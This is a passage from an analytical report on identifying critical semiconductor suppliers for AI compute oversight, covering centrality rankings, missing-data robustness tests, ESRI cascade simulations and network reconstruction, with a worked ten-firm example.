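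Bloomberg's database reports how much business each link represents, but some of the published values can't be right. One table in Graham and colleagues' paper gives ASML's business with TSMC as about $193 billion, though ASML's total revenue was $37 billion. Another table in the paper gives the same business as $5.6 billion.

The number of links is also doubtful. Graham and colleagues report how many partners each of their eight leading firms has, and these counts add up to 179. Even if all 28 possible pairs among the eight were partners, and the sum therefore counted 28 links twice, there would be at least 151 different links, more than the 140 in the whole network. The partner counts may come from a larger set of links than the ranking does, but it would be unwise to rely on the exact scores until someone clears this up.

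### What the measure rewards

Graham and colleagues' betweenness scores also seem to ignore which way goods flow. In a network without loops, a firm can lie only between the firms above it and the firms below it. TSMC has 121 other firms around it. The best possible split is 60 above and 61 below, which gives a maximum score of

60 × 61 = 3,660.

TSMC's score of 4,850 is possible in a directed graph only if at least nineteen firms are both upstream and downstream of it, which seems unlikely with 140 links. If the software treated every link as running both ways, the maximum would be 7,260 and the score would make sense.

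This would explain why the design-software firms rank so high. Mentor has 24 recorded partners, none of which has a recorded link to another. When the direction of links is ignored, the shortest route between two of Mentor's customers usually runs through Mentor. Mentor gets a point for that route, although nothing travels along it. ASML gets fewer points because it has only 15 partners, since few companies can afford its machines. Firms score higher when they have many customers that appear unconnected, and missing data make customers more likely to appear unconnected.

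The researchers' own checks support this. Across the 122 firms, betweenness has a rank correlation of 0.86 with the number of customers but only 0.29 with the same count weighted by the value of the business. Graham and colleagues then judged how much customers depend on each firm. They named TSMC and ASML as the most critical bottlenecks and classed Cadence and Synopsys as "non-critical". That seems harsh on two firms with only one other large competitor in their market. Still, Cadence and Synopsys hold third and fourth place by betweenness, while one of the two firms named most critical is eighth.

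Cen and colleagues' results show how much rankings can depend on the measure, even when the documents stay the same. TSMC is outside the top fifteen by number of links but first by SpringRank. The choice of which links to include can have a similar effect. Nvidia ranks eighth by PageRank, which covers only supply links, but second when every kind of relationship counts.

### Experiments with random gaps

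Researchers have studied missing data in networks for decades, usually by deleting part of a complete network and checking whether the ranking stays the same. Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt (2006), in *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data*, used random networks of different sizes and densities to test four kinds of error separately: deleted nodes, deleted links, false nodes and false links. Accuracy declined smoothly and predictably as errors increased. They concluded that it should be possible to calculate confidence intervals for centrality scores, at least for random networks with random errors.

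Martin and Niemeyer (2017), in *Estimating the sensitivity of centrality measures w.r.t. measurement errors*, express the damage as a probability. Pick two nodes at random. How likely is it that the one with the higher score in the incomplete network also has the higher score in the complete one? They call this the sensitivity of a measure:

sensitivity = pairs in the same order ÷ (pairs in the same order + pairs in the opposite order).

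The name is slightly confusing, because a high value means that the measure is robust. A value of 100 per cent means that the order did not change, and 50 per cent is no better than chance. Pairs that tie in either network don't count.

The table gives their average results when 30 per cent of links are missing at random. The number of nodes is in brackets.

| Network | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank | Closeness | Eigenvector |
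|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph (100) | 85% | 79% | 80% | 81% | 80% |
| Dolphins (62) | 93% | 83% | 86% | 85% | 86% |
| Jazz musicians (198) | 96% | 90% | 93% | 92% | 95% |
| Proteins (1,458) | 96% | 91% | 83% | 76% | 76% |
| Hamsterster, a social network (1,788) | 97% | 91% | 92% | 92% | 93% |

Degree held up best in all five networks. Lucchese similarly judged degree "far more resistant" than betweenness in networks of companies that share board members. Lucchese tested six such networks against fifteen kinds of data fault, including misspelled names and better information on large firms than on small ones.

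The protein network is probably the most similar to a supplier graph because it is sparse, with 1.3 links per node compared with about 1.1 in Graham and colleagues' network. Sparse networks have few alternative routes, so losing one link can cut off a whole branch. That may be why closeness and eigenvector centrality do so badly in the protein network.

Betweenness does surprisingly well in the same network, with 91 per cent. But that figure is an average over all pairs of nodes, and a regulator cares mainly about a few of them, so it isn't necessarily a good sign for chip data.

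### Deleting the optics maker

The ten-firm example shows how a good average can hide a serious mistake. If the data leave out the optics maker, the lithography maker has no recorded supplier. It no longer lies on a path between two other firms, so its betweenness falls from 6 to 0. The foundry has one firm above it instead of two, and still five below, so its score falls from 10 to 5. Designer 1 drops from 13 to 10.5 and designer 2 from 2 to 1.5.

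The lithography maker has fallen from third to joint last, level with the clouds, yet Martin and Niemeyer's measure shows little change. Among the nine remaining firms, 20 pairs keep their order and only one reverses, the lithography maker and designer 2. The lithography maker used to rank above five firms with a score of 0, but it now ties with them, and the measure excludes ties. The sensitivity is therefore 20 ÷ 21, or about 95 per cent.

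Other measures suffer from other gaps. A firm's reversed PageRank depends only on what happens downstream, so deleting the optics maker changes no other firm's score. But suppose the data leave out memory maker 1 instead. Designer 1 now divides its score between two suppliers rather than three, and designer 2 gives all of its score to the foundry. The foundry's score rises from 0.374 to

0.15 + 0.85 × (0.469 ÷ 2 + 0.214) = 0.531,

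a gain of 42 per cent because another company kept its customers secret. Betweenness barely reacts to the same gap. The foundry stays at 10, while designer 1 falls from 13 to 10.5.

So no measure is robust in general. An analyst has to know which firms the data are likely to leave out before choosing one.

### Gaps that depend on position or secrecy

The gaps in real supplier data aren't random. Some depend on a firm's position, as when a commercial database can't trace a supply chain past the first private company. Others come from secrecy, and firms may have the most reason to hide the links that regulators most want to see, such as those involving smuggled chips.

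Köse and colleagues found that S&P Capital IQ contains only 380 of the 1,692 links on the websites. That overlap is still 2.3 times what chance would produce, so both sources are picking up something real. But the gaps are uneven. When the researchers split the firms into a well-connected core of 125 and a periphery of 368, they found that S&P contains 40 per cent of the website links between two core firms and only 11 per cent of those between two peripheral firms.

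The fish-in-a-lake method gives a rough estimate of coverage for each group.

| Links between | In S&P | On websites | In both | Estimated total | Combined coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two core firms | 1,498 | 552 | 221 | 3,700 | 49% |
| A core and a peripheral firm | 1,086 | 790 | 119 | 7,200 | 24% |
| Two peripheral firms | 447 | 350 | 40 | 3,900 | 19% |

Part of this difference results from the researchers defining the core by its many recorded links. Even so, the data seem thinnest for obscure firms, where a graph should help most.

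The experiments closest to these conditions are less reassuring than those with random gaps. *The impact of partially missing communities on the reliability of centrality measures* (Martin, 2017) cites work by Smith and colleagues which found that rankings become less reliable when the missing nodes are central. This is a concern for a supplier graph because a hidden firm may be a sole supplier.

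Martin's own experiments concern nodes that go missing in groups, as when an English-language search misses a whole cluster of Japanese materials firms. In simulated networks of 1,000 nodes, grouped gaps usually do less harm than random ones, presumably because the rest of the network stays intact. For one type of network with evenly spread links and strong communities, Martin's fitted model puts the correlation between the observed and true degree rankings at about 0.65 when 30 per cent of nodes are missing at random, and 0.76 when the missing nodes cluster. This advantage is less consistent in networks dominated by a few hubs, which look more like the chip industry. Martin writes in the summary that betweenness becomes less reliable there, although one of the fitted models shows almost no change for betweenness and a small drop for closeness.

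This result provides limited reassurance because Martin checks only the ranking of the firms that remain. If the data omit all the photoresist makers, the ranking will too, even if it orders the other firms almost perfectly.

The way researchers collect links can matter as much as the number they miss. Sarkar, Bhowmick and colleagues (2016), in *Sensitivity and Reliability in Incomplete Networks*, deleted links from a network of 115 football teams. When they increased random deletions from 2 to 30 per cent, average betweenness fell from 0.394 to 0.358. When they imitated a crawler working outwards from a starting point, the same increase cut it from 0.391 to 0.198. Crawling leaves a network shaped like a tree, which exaggerates the role of the nodes that connect its branches. Cen and colleagues' search also works outwards, though only one step from each of its 36 starting points, so their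 betweenness scores for those 36 are probably too high.

In *Sampling from Social Networks with Attributes*, Wagner, Singer and colleagues (2017) simulated networks of 10,000 nodes, a fifth of which belonged to a minority group. When nodes were more likely to link to the other group than to their own, minority nodes ended up with far more links each. A random sample of nodes then tended to miss the biggest hubs and misstated the two groups' relative importance. Supply chains are likely to share this problem because they have the same structure. Foundries sell to chip designers, not to other foundries, and a handful of suppliers serve many buyers.

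None of these experiments uses supplier data, but Köse and colleagues compared two sources of it by counting the suppliers and customers of 493 companies that appear in both. The rank correlation between the sources is 0.38 for the number of suppliers and 0.40 for the number of customers. If the counts followed a bell curve, the sources would rank about 63 per cent of company pairs in the same order. By comparison, degree kept at least 93 per cent of pairs in order in Martin and Niemeyer's four real networks, even with 30 per cent of links missing.

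The comparison is imperfect because both sources are incomplete and the conversion is rough. Even so, switching between two reputable sources drastically changes the ranking by degree, the measure least affected by missing data. The results for random gaps therefore greatly overstate how reliable a chip ranking is.

### Testing a ranking before publishing it

Nobody has the complete supply network, so an analyst can't check a supplier ranking against it. Martin and Niemeyer suggest estimating the effect of missing data by removing more. An analyst who thinks 30 per cent of the links are missing can delete another 30 per cent from the available data and see how much the ranking changes. The method assumes that the second loss changes the ranking about as much as the first did. In their tests on real networks, it worked in nearly every case for PageRank with 10 per cent errors, but it worked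 less well as errors grew and least well when nodes were missing.

They also tried to repair networks by adding random links until the number was right, but this seldom worked on real data. In a network with hubs, it works poorly because most possible pairs consist of two small firms, so most of the added links join companies that have no reason to trade.

A test for supplier graphs needs to both delete and add links, but the added links should be based on what engineers know about production.

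1. List the known gaps and errors, each with a range of plausible rates. The estimates above would put the missing share at about half for links between core firms and four fifths for links between peripheral ones. For links that a language model extracted, include false ones too. About 12 per cent of the pages that Köse and colleagues' model flagged did not describe a business relationship.
2. Make a thousand altered copies of the graph. In each copy, delete links at rates drawn from those ranges. Then add unnamed suppliers above any firm whose essential inputs have no recorded source.
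3. Compute every measure again in every copy.
4. For each firm, report the range that contains 90 per cent of its ranks, and how often it made the top ten.
5. Repeat the exercise with a second source of links.

The rates are guesses, so the analyst should publish them and show how the results change when the rates do. Steps 2 to 4 take little computing time for a graph of a few thousand firms. Most of the work is deciding which inputs lack a source, which requires someone who knows how chips are made.

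A small version of the test can be done by hand on the ten-firm graph, where the main uncertainty is how far upstream the data reach. The table shows betweenness for four versions of the graph: without the optics maker, as recorded, with the optics maker's glass supplier added, and with that supplier's own supplier added as well.

| Firm | Optics maker missing | As recorded | Glassmaker added | Glassmaker and its supplier added |
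|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer 1 | 10.5 | 13 | 15.5 | 18 |
| Foundry | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Lithography maker | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Optics maker | – | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| Designer 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

Designer 1 and the foundry are always first or second, so an analyst can be fairly confident that both belong near the top but can't tell which ranks higher. The lithography maker ranks anywhere from joint second to joint last, and the optics maker anywhere from fourth to joint last. A regulator who saw only the recorded scores would probably leave the optics maker off the list, but one who saw the ranges would find out who supplies it before deciding.

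Given these ranges, an analyst could list two firms in order only if the same one ranks higher in at least 90 per cent of the altered copies, and otherwise group them without an order. The 90 per cent threshold is a convention, like the 95 per cent that statisticians often use. A firm that scores 0 because the data lack its suppliers or its customers should appear as "not ranked", never as last.

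In some cases it would be better to publish no ranking at all:

- The top places go almost entirely to the names that the researchers searched for.
- Removing or restoring a single firm changes much of the list.
- A second source of similar quality gives a very different list, and nobody can explain why.
- Nobody can put an upper limit on the share of links missing from a layer that the ranking claims to cover.

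If someone used Cen and colleagues' ranking by number of links to choose suppliers to watch, it would fail on the first of these, though they didn't design it for that purpose. Graham and colleagues' top eight would probably fail on the last, because their network leaves out the deeper suppliers and they don't estimate how many there are. Köse and colleagues published trends for well-known firms rather than a full ranking, which suits their data better.

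The test can show where a missing firm would matter, though it can't name a firm that appears in no source. In the last column of the table, the glassmaker scores 8, well ahead of designer 2, although the original data contained no sign of it. If unnamed suppliers upstream of ASML or Zeiss often ranked near the top in the altered copies, the regulator's next step would be to ask those two companies whom they buy from.

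## Simulating the loss of a supplier

Analysts use centrality scores to infer a firm's importance from its position in the supply chain. They can also estimate it more directly by shutting down the firm in a computer model of the chain, following the shortages from customer to customer, and adding up the lost output. For this they need to know which inputs each buyer cannot do without, as well as who supplies whom, because the result depends heavily on those essential inputs.

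### How ESRI works

*Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Economic Systemic Risk Index (ESRI), the share of a network's output lost in a simulation when one firm closes. The calculation has five steps.

1. Set the firm's output to zero.
2. Cut its customers' output to what they can still make without its deliveries.
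3. Cut its suppliers' output by the share of their sales that went to the closed firm.
4. Pass the cuts on to the customers' customers and the suppliers' suppliers, and repeat until no firm's output changes by more than 1 per cent of its normal level.
5. Weight each firm's loss by its sales, and add up the losses.

In symbols,

ESRI of j = Σ (s(i) ÷ S) × (1 − h(i)), summed over all firms i,

where s(i) is firm i's sales, S is the sales of all firms together, and h(i) is the fraction of its normal output that firm i still produces at the end.

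ESRI calculates the effects of missing deliveries and missing orders separately, then assigns each firm the worse of its two results. It therefore leaves out losses that begin as a shortage and turn into a fall in demand. If memory maker 1 closes in the ten-firm graph, for example, the designers make fewer accelerators and need fewer processors, so the foundry loses orders too. Diem and colleagues acknowledge this gap but don't know how large it is.

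### What a buyer can make without an input

Step 2 needs a *production function*, a formula for how much a firm can make from the inputs it has. Let a(k) be the fraction of input k that still arrives, and q(k) the share of the firm's spending that normally goes on it. The simplest choice is the linear function,

output = Σ q(k) × a(k), summed over all inputs,

where output is a fraction of the normal level. Each missing input costs the firm in proportion to its price. This suits a shop, which can go on selling trousers when it runs out of shirts.

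The Leontief function, named after the economist Wassily Leontief, suits a factory that follows a fixed recipe:

output = the smallest a(k) among all inputs.

If an accelerator needs one processor and eight stacks of memory, and only half the memory arrives, the designer can ship only half as many accelerators, however many processors it has.

Diem and colleagues mainly use a mixture, the generalised Leontief function. It divides inputs into essential and non-essential ones, and output is the smaller of two numbers:

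- the smallest a(k) among the essential inputs
- E + Σ q(k) × a(k), summed over the non-essential inputs, where E is the share of spending that goes on essential ones.

The earlier foundry spends 0.1 per cent of its budget on a special gas. If its canteen costs the same, losing either supplier cuts output by 0.1 per cent under the linear function and closes the foundry under the Leontief function. The generalised function is much more sensible, because losing the gas closes the foundry while losing the canteen cuts output by 0.1 per cent. *ESRIcascade.jl* (Devetak and Klimek, 2026), which describes a software package for computing the index, adds a third class for inputs with no short-run effect, such as consulting.

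The modeller has to decide which inputs are essential, and Diem and colleagues use industry codes to do so. Roughly, they treat anything that one producer of physical goods sells to another as essential, and never treat services as essential. Under that rule, a chip designer could lose its design software with little effect on its simulated output. If the statistics office classed the designer as a service firm because it owns no factory, none of its inputs would count as essential, including the processors.

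The codes cause another problem, because the model treats all of a buyer's suppliers in the same industry as perfect substitutes. The European classification puts processors and memory chips in the same four-digit class, electronic components. ESRI would therefore count extra memory as a replacement for a designer's missing processors, and the same error occurs with reversed PageRank.

### Thirty-two Hungarian firms

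Diem and colleagues ran the simulation on Hungarian tax records for 2017, closing each of 91,595 firms in turn. For 99.8 per cent of the firms, closure put less than 1 per cent of output at risk, but closing any one of 32 firms put about 23 per cent at risk.

The 32 scores are so similar because the firms depend on each other. About two thirds of them form a group in which the failure of one brings down the rest, so each failure causes the same loss. The others supply that group. Some are small firms that would look harmless if they sold the same goods to different customers, and a second source for those goods could remove most of the danger. The list also changes quickly, since only 20 of the 32 riskiest firms in 2016 were still among the riskiest a year later.

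Whether this group exists depends on the production function. If every firm has a Leontief function, 66 firms each put about 42 per cent of output at risk. With linear functions, the group disappears even though the network is the same.

*Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) found an even larger effect in simulated national economies. When most inputs had substitutes, the closure of a firm in Finland reduced output by about 0.002 per cent on average. When buyers could not substitute at all, the average reduction was 29 per cent. An average loss that large can't be right for a country with more than 600,000 firms, so the no-substitution figures are best read as a limit.

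The effects of losing a supplier also depend on which firm within an industry is hit. Diem and colleagues simulated several shocks that each initially cut the output of Hungary's electronic components sector by 18 per cent. In one they closed a single firm, and in another they cut a different firm's output by 59 per cent. The damage fell on quite different parts of the economy. More than half of all pairs of firms in the sector shared no type of input. A regulator who treats "chipmaking" as one node would miss these differences.

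### Sales as a measure of importance

A 1978 result by the economist Charles Hulten suggests that much of this work is unnecessary. He showed that, in an efficient economy, a small percentage change in a firm's productivity changes total output by that percentage multiplied by the ratio of the firm's sales to GDP. If firms already use their inputs as well as they can, small adjustments elsewhere in the network don't affect total output, to a first approximation. A regulator could then rank suppliers by revenue and ignore who sells to whom.

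David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi replied in 2019 that the approximation can fail badly for large shocks. Closure is the largest shock a firm can suffer. Bhattathiripad and Veetil explain that the terms the approximation omits depend on the network and on how easily buyers can substitute one input for another.

A cheap input shows how fast the approximation breaks down. Suppose an input makes up 0.1 per cent of a product's cost and is fairly hard to replace, with what economists call an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If a fraction z of the input remains, output is

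1 ÷ (0.999 + 0.001 ÷ z).

| Cut in the input | Lost output, by Hulten's rule | Lost output, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| 90% | 0.09% | 0.89% |
| 99% | 0.099% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100% |

Hulten's rule works very well for the first row but is no use for the last. A regulator could use the gallium refiner's sales to estimate how much a slightly worse year would cost the chip industry, but not how much an embargo would.

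The Hungarian results fit this pattern. Size predicts ESRI well for most firms, with an R² of 0.90 on logarithmic scales, but the largest of the 32 riskiest firms is roughly 10,000 times the size of the smallest. Revenue is therefore a reasonable way to sort ordinary firms but a poor way to find the riskiest ones, which a watch list is meant to identify.

### Closing each firm in the ten-firm graph

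The invented ten-firm supply chain is small enough to simulate by hand once it has some quantities. Suppose it makes 100 accelerators a year, 90 from designer 1 and 10 from designer 2. Each accelerator needs both logic (the processor) and memory. Memory maker 1 supplies 60 per cent of designer 1's memory and all of designer 2's, and memory maker 2 supplies the rest. No firm holds inventory or has spare capacity.

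If memory maker 1 closes, designer 1 can still make 40 per cent of its 90 accelerators, which is 36, and designer 2 can make none. The loss is therefore

0.6 × 90 + 10 = 64.

The table counts lost accelerators instead of lost sales because a body that governs compute cares about accelerators. ESRI adds up every firm's sales, so it counts the value of one processor at the foundry, again at the designer and again at the cloud. The linear column assumes that each designer spends half its money on logic and half on memory.

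| Firm closed | Lost accelerators, essential inputs | Lost accelerators, linear | Betweenness | Reversed PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optics maker | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0.547 |
| Lithography maker | 100 | 50 | 6 | 0.468 |
| Foundry | 100 | 50 | 10 | 0.374 |
| Designer 1 | 90 | 90 | 13 | 0.469 |
| Memory maker 1 | 64 | 32 | 0 | 0.374 |
| Memory maker 2 | 36 | 18 | 0 | 0.283 |
| Designer 2 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.214 |

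The clouds are missing because closing one would not stop anyone from making accelerators, provided that the other two bought them.

With linear functions, designer 1 ranks as the most important firm by a wide margin, and the foundry appears half as important as it is. ESRI would have the same error if its industry codes put processors and memory in one class.

The simulation separates the foundry from memory maker 1, which reversed PageRank could not do. Otherwise reversed PageRank does fairly well, putting 15 of the 18 pairs of firms with different losses in the right order, compared with nine for betweenness. The repaired reversed PageRank, in which each buyer passes its full score to every essential type of input, gets 17 pairs right. It wrongly ranks memory maker 1 above designer 1 because it doesn't account for designer 1 making nine tenths of the accelerators.

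Most of the improvement came from marking which inputs are essential, and much less came from the simulation. This is encouraging for anyone who knows which inputs are essential but has no data on quantities, though we can't tell from ten invented firms how often this result would hold.

Evidence from the car industry supports this. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* simulates about 77,000 firms that search weekly for a replacement after losing a supplier. In one version, a firm could replace a failed supplier with any other that shared a product with it, which gave the typical buyer about 31,000 candidates. When the researchers required a product similar to the missing one, the damage from the failure of a hub grew four- to fivefold. Using network structure alone, they correctly predicted 20 of the 50 suppliers whose failure did the most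 damage. Adding a measure of how replaceable each supplier's products are raised that to 32. Only 6 per cent of the links came with product data, and the researchers estimated the rest. Under other reasonable settings, the increase in damage could be as small as 1.2-fold or as large as 18-fold.

### Replacement, and two failures at once

The losses in the table assume that no rival steps in. ESRI allows for some replacement by reducing the shock from a supplier with a small market share. In the version that Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026), in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, use, the shock is multiplied by

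the supplier's former sales ÷ what its industry can still produce,

up to a maximum of 1. For memory maker 2 this is 36 ÷ 64, or 0.56, so its loss falls from 36 accelerators to about 20. Memory maker 1 gets no reduction, because it is larger than its only rival.

The formula therefore assumes that memory maker 1 can raise its output by a quarter as soon as memory maker 2 closes. If its plants are already running at full capacity, it can't do this, and the loss stays at 36. Market share is a weak guide to spare capacity, and in a shortage it could be badly misleading.

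The reduction also disappears when rivals fail together. Closing one memory maker would remove 64 accelerators and closing the other would remove 20, a total of 84, but closing both would remove all 100. Fialkowski and colleagues found far more extreme cases in Ecuador's tax data. In the worst, two firms' separate failures would reduce output by a combined 0.36 per cent, but their joint failure would reduce it by 94 per cent, 257 times as much. Only 0.14 per cent of two million random pairs, however, had a joint loss more than four times the sum of their separate losses.

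One earthquake or blockade can stop several firms at once, so simulations need to cover paired failures even when they are rare. A regulator who simulates closing one firm at a time could conclude that two neighbouring suppliers are both safe to lose because each is the other's backup, and so miss the harm from losing both.

### Machines, materials and installed compute

The table also gives the lithography maker the same loss as the foundry, which is wrong in the short run. Memory is a material, because every accelerator uses some up. A lithography machine is a *capital good*, which the foundry buys once and uses for years. If the lithography maker closes, the installed machines keep running, but the foundry loses servicing, spare parts and the new machines it needs to expand.

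ESRI doesn't make this distinction. Diem and colleagues hold each firm's own equipment fixed, but they build their network from payments, and a payment for a machine looks much like a payment for gas. The rounds of the simulation also have no set length, so a result of 100 per cent could describe losses next week or at the end of the decade.

Cloud providers, by contrast, own *installed compute*, the accelerators already in data centres. If a provider fails, that compute goes offline at once, but next year's accelerator production may not change at all.

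Measuring the compute available to users at a given date helps compare all three on one scale. The following assumptions are illustrative, not estimates of the real industry.

- **Stock and growth.** The clouds start with 200 accelerators. The industry makes 100 in the first year, 150 in the second and 200 in the third, at a steady rate within each year, and none wear out.
- **Clouds.** Cloud 3 holds 80 of the first 200, and clouds 1 and 2 hold 60 each. A failed cloud's machines stay off, and the other clouds buy the new accelerators it would have bought.
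- **Foundry.** No replacement within three years.
- **Memory makers.** Their market shares stay the same as production grows. If one fails, the other replaces all the missing memory after two years.
- **Designers.** A buyer takes over the designs and restarts production after six months.
- **Lithography maker.** Without servicing, output from the installed machines falls by 2 percentage points a month. Without new machines, there is no growth after the first year.
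- **Optics maker.** The lithography maker can still service old machines but can't build new ones, so only the growth is lost.

Each figure is the percentage of compute missing, compared with a world in which the firm had not failed.

| Firm closed | One month | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 4 | 33 | 69 |
| Lithography maker | under 0.1 | 4 | 40 |
| Memory maker 1 | 3 | 21 | 25 |
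| Optics maker | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Memory maker 2 | 1 | 12 | 14 |
| Cloud 3 | 38 | 27 | 12 |
| Cloud 1 or 2 | 29 | 20 | 9 |
| Designer 1 | 4 | 15 | 7 |
| Designer 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 1 |

For example, the foundry's failure removes 100 of the 300 accelerators there would otherwise have been in the first year, or a third of the compute. After three years, 450 out of 650 are missing.

The ranking changes almost completely depending on how long after the loss the damage is measured. Losing a cloud does the most damage after a month, although reversed PageRank ranks the clouds last. Losing the optics maker does no damage in the first year, but by the third year it does more than losing any cloud. Removing Designer 1 eliminated 90 of 100 accelerators in the simple simulation, but here it ends up near the bottom because its designs remain available after it is gone.

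These results depend on the assumptions, and the one about servicing is especially uncertain. If output from the old machines fell by 5 points a month instead of 2, the lithography maker's failure would reduce compute by 10 per cent after one year and 56 per cent after three. Engineers at ASML and TSMC could probably narrow that range quickly, using knowledge that a list of edges doesn't contain.

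A failure at the optics maker would take effect slowly enough to give a regulator months to respond, whereas a failure at a large cloud provider would leave no time.

### Rebuilding a network from totals

Few countries have tax records like Hungary's, so researchers have tried to compute ESRI without them. One approach, *network reconstruction*, estimates the missing links from information that is easier to get, such as each firm's total sales and purchases. The basic version borrows the idea of gravity, that large bodies attract each other more:

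probability that i supplies j = z × s(i) × b(j) ÷ (1 + z × s(i) × b(j)),

where s(i) is what firm i sells, b(j) is what firm j buys, and z is a number that makes the expected count of links come out right. The researchers then draw many random networks from these probabilities, put money on the links so that each firm's totals roughly match, and run the simulation on each network.

Inferring supply links from company size alone produces some implausible ones. Devetak and Mandel (2026) point out in *Industry Aware Firm Level Network Reconstruction* that a large forestry company and a large carmaker would probably be shown as trading partners. Their method multiplies the size-based estimate by the flow of money between the two companies' industries, which governments publish in input–output tables.

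*Inferring firm-level supply chain networks with realistic systemic risk* (Fessina, Cimini and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable test, in which the researchers hid the links in the true network of 29,089 Ecuadorian firms and tried to recover each firm's ESRI. Their two best models produced scores that had a correlation of about 0.8 with the true ones and found seven of the ten riskiest firms. One model requires data on how much each firm buys from each industry. The other estimates these purchases from input–output tables and does nearly as well for single firms. Models with less information exaggerated both the number of very risky firms and the damage they could do.

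Devetak and Mandel got a much less encouraging result for Hungary. Their networks matched the flows between industries almost perfectly, but they concluded that ESRI was still "misspecified". Their method uses much the same information as the second Ecuadorian model, so the two studies are hard to reconcile. Fessina and colleagues dropped links worth less than $22,300 and matched the number of links in each industry, which may have made their task easier.

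In *Inferring supply networks from mobile phone data to estimate systemic risk*, Reisch, Heiler and colleagues (2021) used telephone records to identify supply links. They found that two firms whose phones were connected for more than a minute a day had about a 90 per cent chance of being supplier and customer. This method can find links that nobody discloses, but the 90 per cent figure comes from a tiny sample of at most 75 links. It also relies on data from one national phone company, whose records would show little of the trade between ASML and TSMC.

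### Size, customers and sector as shortcuts

Bhattathiripad and Veetil asked whether a regulator needs to know the network at all. They reconstructed the whole American economy as a network of 6.46 million firms and 340 million links, and simulated the failure of individual firms. They then tested how well three simple measures could reproduce the results, fitting the best possible rising curve to each. They did this once with inputs that buyers could mostly replace and once with inputs that buyers could not replace at all.

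The table shows the share of the variation in ESRI that each measure explains, calculated from the reported errors, and each measure's largest error for any single firm, as a percentage of the largest ESRI.

| Measure | Variation explained, with substitution | Without | Worst miss, with substitution | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 79% | 68% | 49% | 87% |
| Number of customers | 51% | 45% | 68% | 90% |
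| Sector score | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Bhattathiripad and Veetil conclude that none of the three is a good proxy. For the sector score this is plainly true, since it gives every firm in an industry the same number. For sales it is rather harsh. A correlation of 0.8, which Fessina and colleagues call very good agreement, accounts for only 64 per cent of the variation. The two studies use different data and the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they disagree less about the evidence than about how good is good enough. (Sales also have a head start, because a firm's ESRI includes the loss of its own output.)

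For a watch list, the largest error matters more than the average one. If customers can't substitute other suppliers, an estimate of the damage from losing a firm that is based on its sales can be off by 87 per cent of the largest ESRI in the country. Some of the firms misjudged this way are small suppliers of something their customers can't buy elsewhere.

Incomplete data can also make the simulated losses too large. When Bhattathiripad and Veetil deleted every link worth less than 1 per cent of the buyer's spending, the average loss from the riskiest 0.1 per cent of firms rose about 1.8 times. The small links had connected buyers to backup suppliers, and without them the remaining suppliers looked harder to replace. Shrinking the network to 10,000 firms also raised the losses, because each firm then represented a larger share of the economy.

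That finding may not carry over to chips, where a small link can be the only source of something essential. If an analyst deletes the link from the gallium refiner, the foundry appears to need no gallium. The simulations could hardly have shown this problem, because in the run without substitution, an input counted as essential only if it made up at least 5 per cent of the buyer's spending. In the other run, a random 1 per cent of links counted as essential. Neither rule suits a chip factory, where engineers can say which cheap inputs would stop production if they ran out.

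### An ESRI for the chip industry

Nobody seems to have published an ESRI for the chip industry. Devetak and Klimek list the uses of the index up to September 2026, including studies of financial stability and decarbonisation, and none of them covers chips. Köse and colleagues cite much of the ESRI literature, but the simulation needs weighted links, and most of the links in their semiconductor network have no weights.

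*Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk* (2026) uses a network of 15,186 companies to forecast how stress at suppliers will affect the reported finances of 116 semiconductor firms one or two quarters ahead. This is useful to an investor or a purchasing manager, but it doesn't estimate how many chips the world would lose if a supplier failed. *From Topology to Trajectory* (2026) simulates disruptions passing through a chip supply chain, but it uses an artificial network because the real data are confidential.

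Computing power is no longer an obstacle. Devetak and Klimek's program simulates closing each of 100,000 firms in turn in seven minutes, a job that used to take 16 hours. It can also model a firm that loses only part of its capacity, and it can weight losses by something other than sales, such as jobs, or accelerators, which a compute regulator could use.

The program needs a table of payments between firms, an industry code for each firm, and a table of which industries' products are essential to which others. For chips, every one of these would have to change:

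- Physical quantities should replace payments wherever possible, or at least the share of a buyer's supply of that particular input.
- Product labels should replace industry codes, so that memory can't stand in for processors.
- Engineers should mark the essential inputs, and say which are materials, which are capital goods and which are services.
- Each essential input needs two times, how long the buyer's stocks would last and how long it would take to qualify another supplier.
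- Each supplier's rivals need an estimate of spare capacity, in place of market share.

Many of the times and capacities would be guesses at first. *Combined climate stress testing of supply-chain networks and the financial system* (2025) handles a similar problem by running an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for how easily firms can replace essential inputs. A simulation of chip supply would need to do the same and give a range of losses for each supplier. The index would still leave out price changes and new supply links. *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (2025) says the index is meant to show where a network is vulnerable, not to reproduce a real disruption fully. Fialkowski and colleagues suggest reading the losses as an upper bound.

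A regulator could start with the last few steps in the supply chain before the data centre. Epoch AI's estimates of the wafers, packaging and memory that each leading designer uses would provide most of the quantities for these steps, and an accelerator is known to need all three. For suppliers further upstream, such as makers of gases, coatings and machine parts, the regulator would have to ask buyers which inputs they could not replace and how long they could operate without them.

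## Measuring the power that control of a supplier gives

Closing a firm in a simulation shows the damage its failure would do, but a captured supplier keeps working. Suppose a new owner of the foundry in the ten-firm example stops selling processors to designer 2 and sells them to designer 1 instead. If the memory makers redirect their deliveries too, the industry still makes 100 accelerators a year. A simulation that adds up lost accelerators would show no damage, although designer 2 would have nothing to sell. A measure of capture therefore has to include the supplier's power over particular buyers.

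### Denying access and gathering information

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes two ways a government can use the hubs of an economic network. The *chokepoint effect* is the ability to cut others off from a hub or penalise them for using it. The *panopticon effect* is the ability to collect the information that passes through a hub, and is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate.

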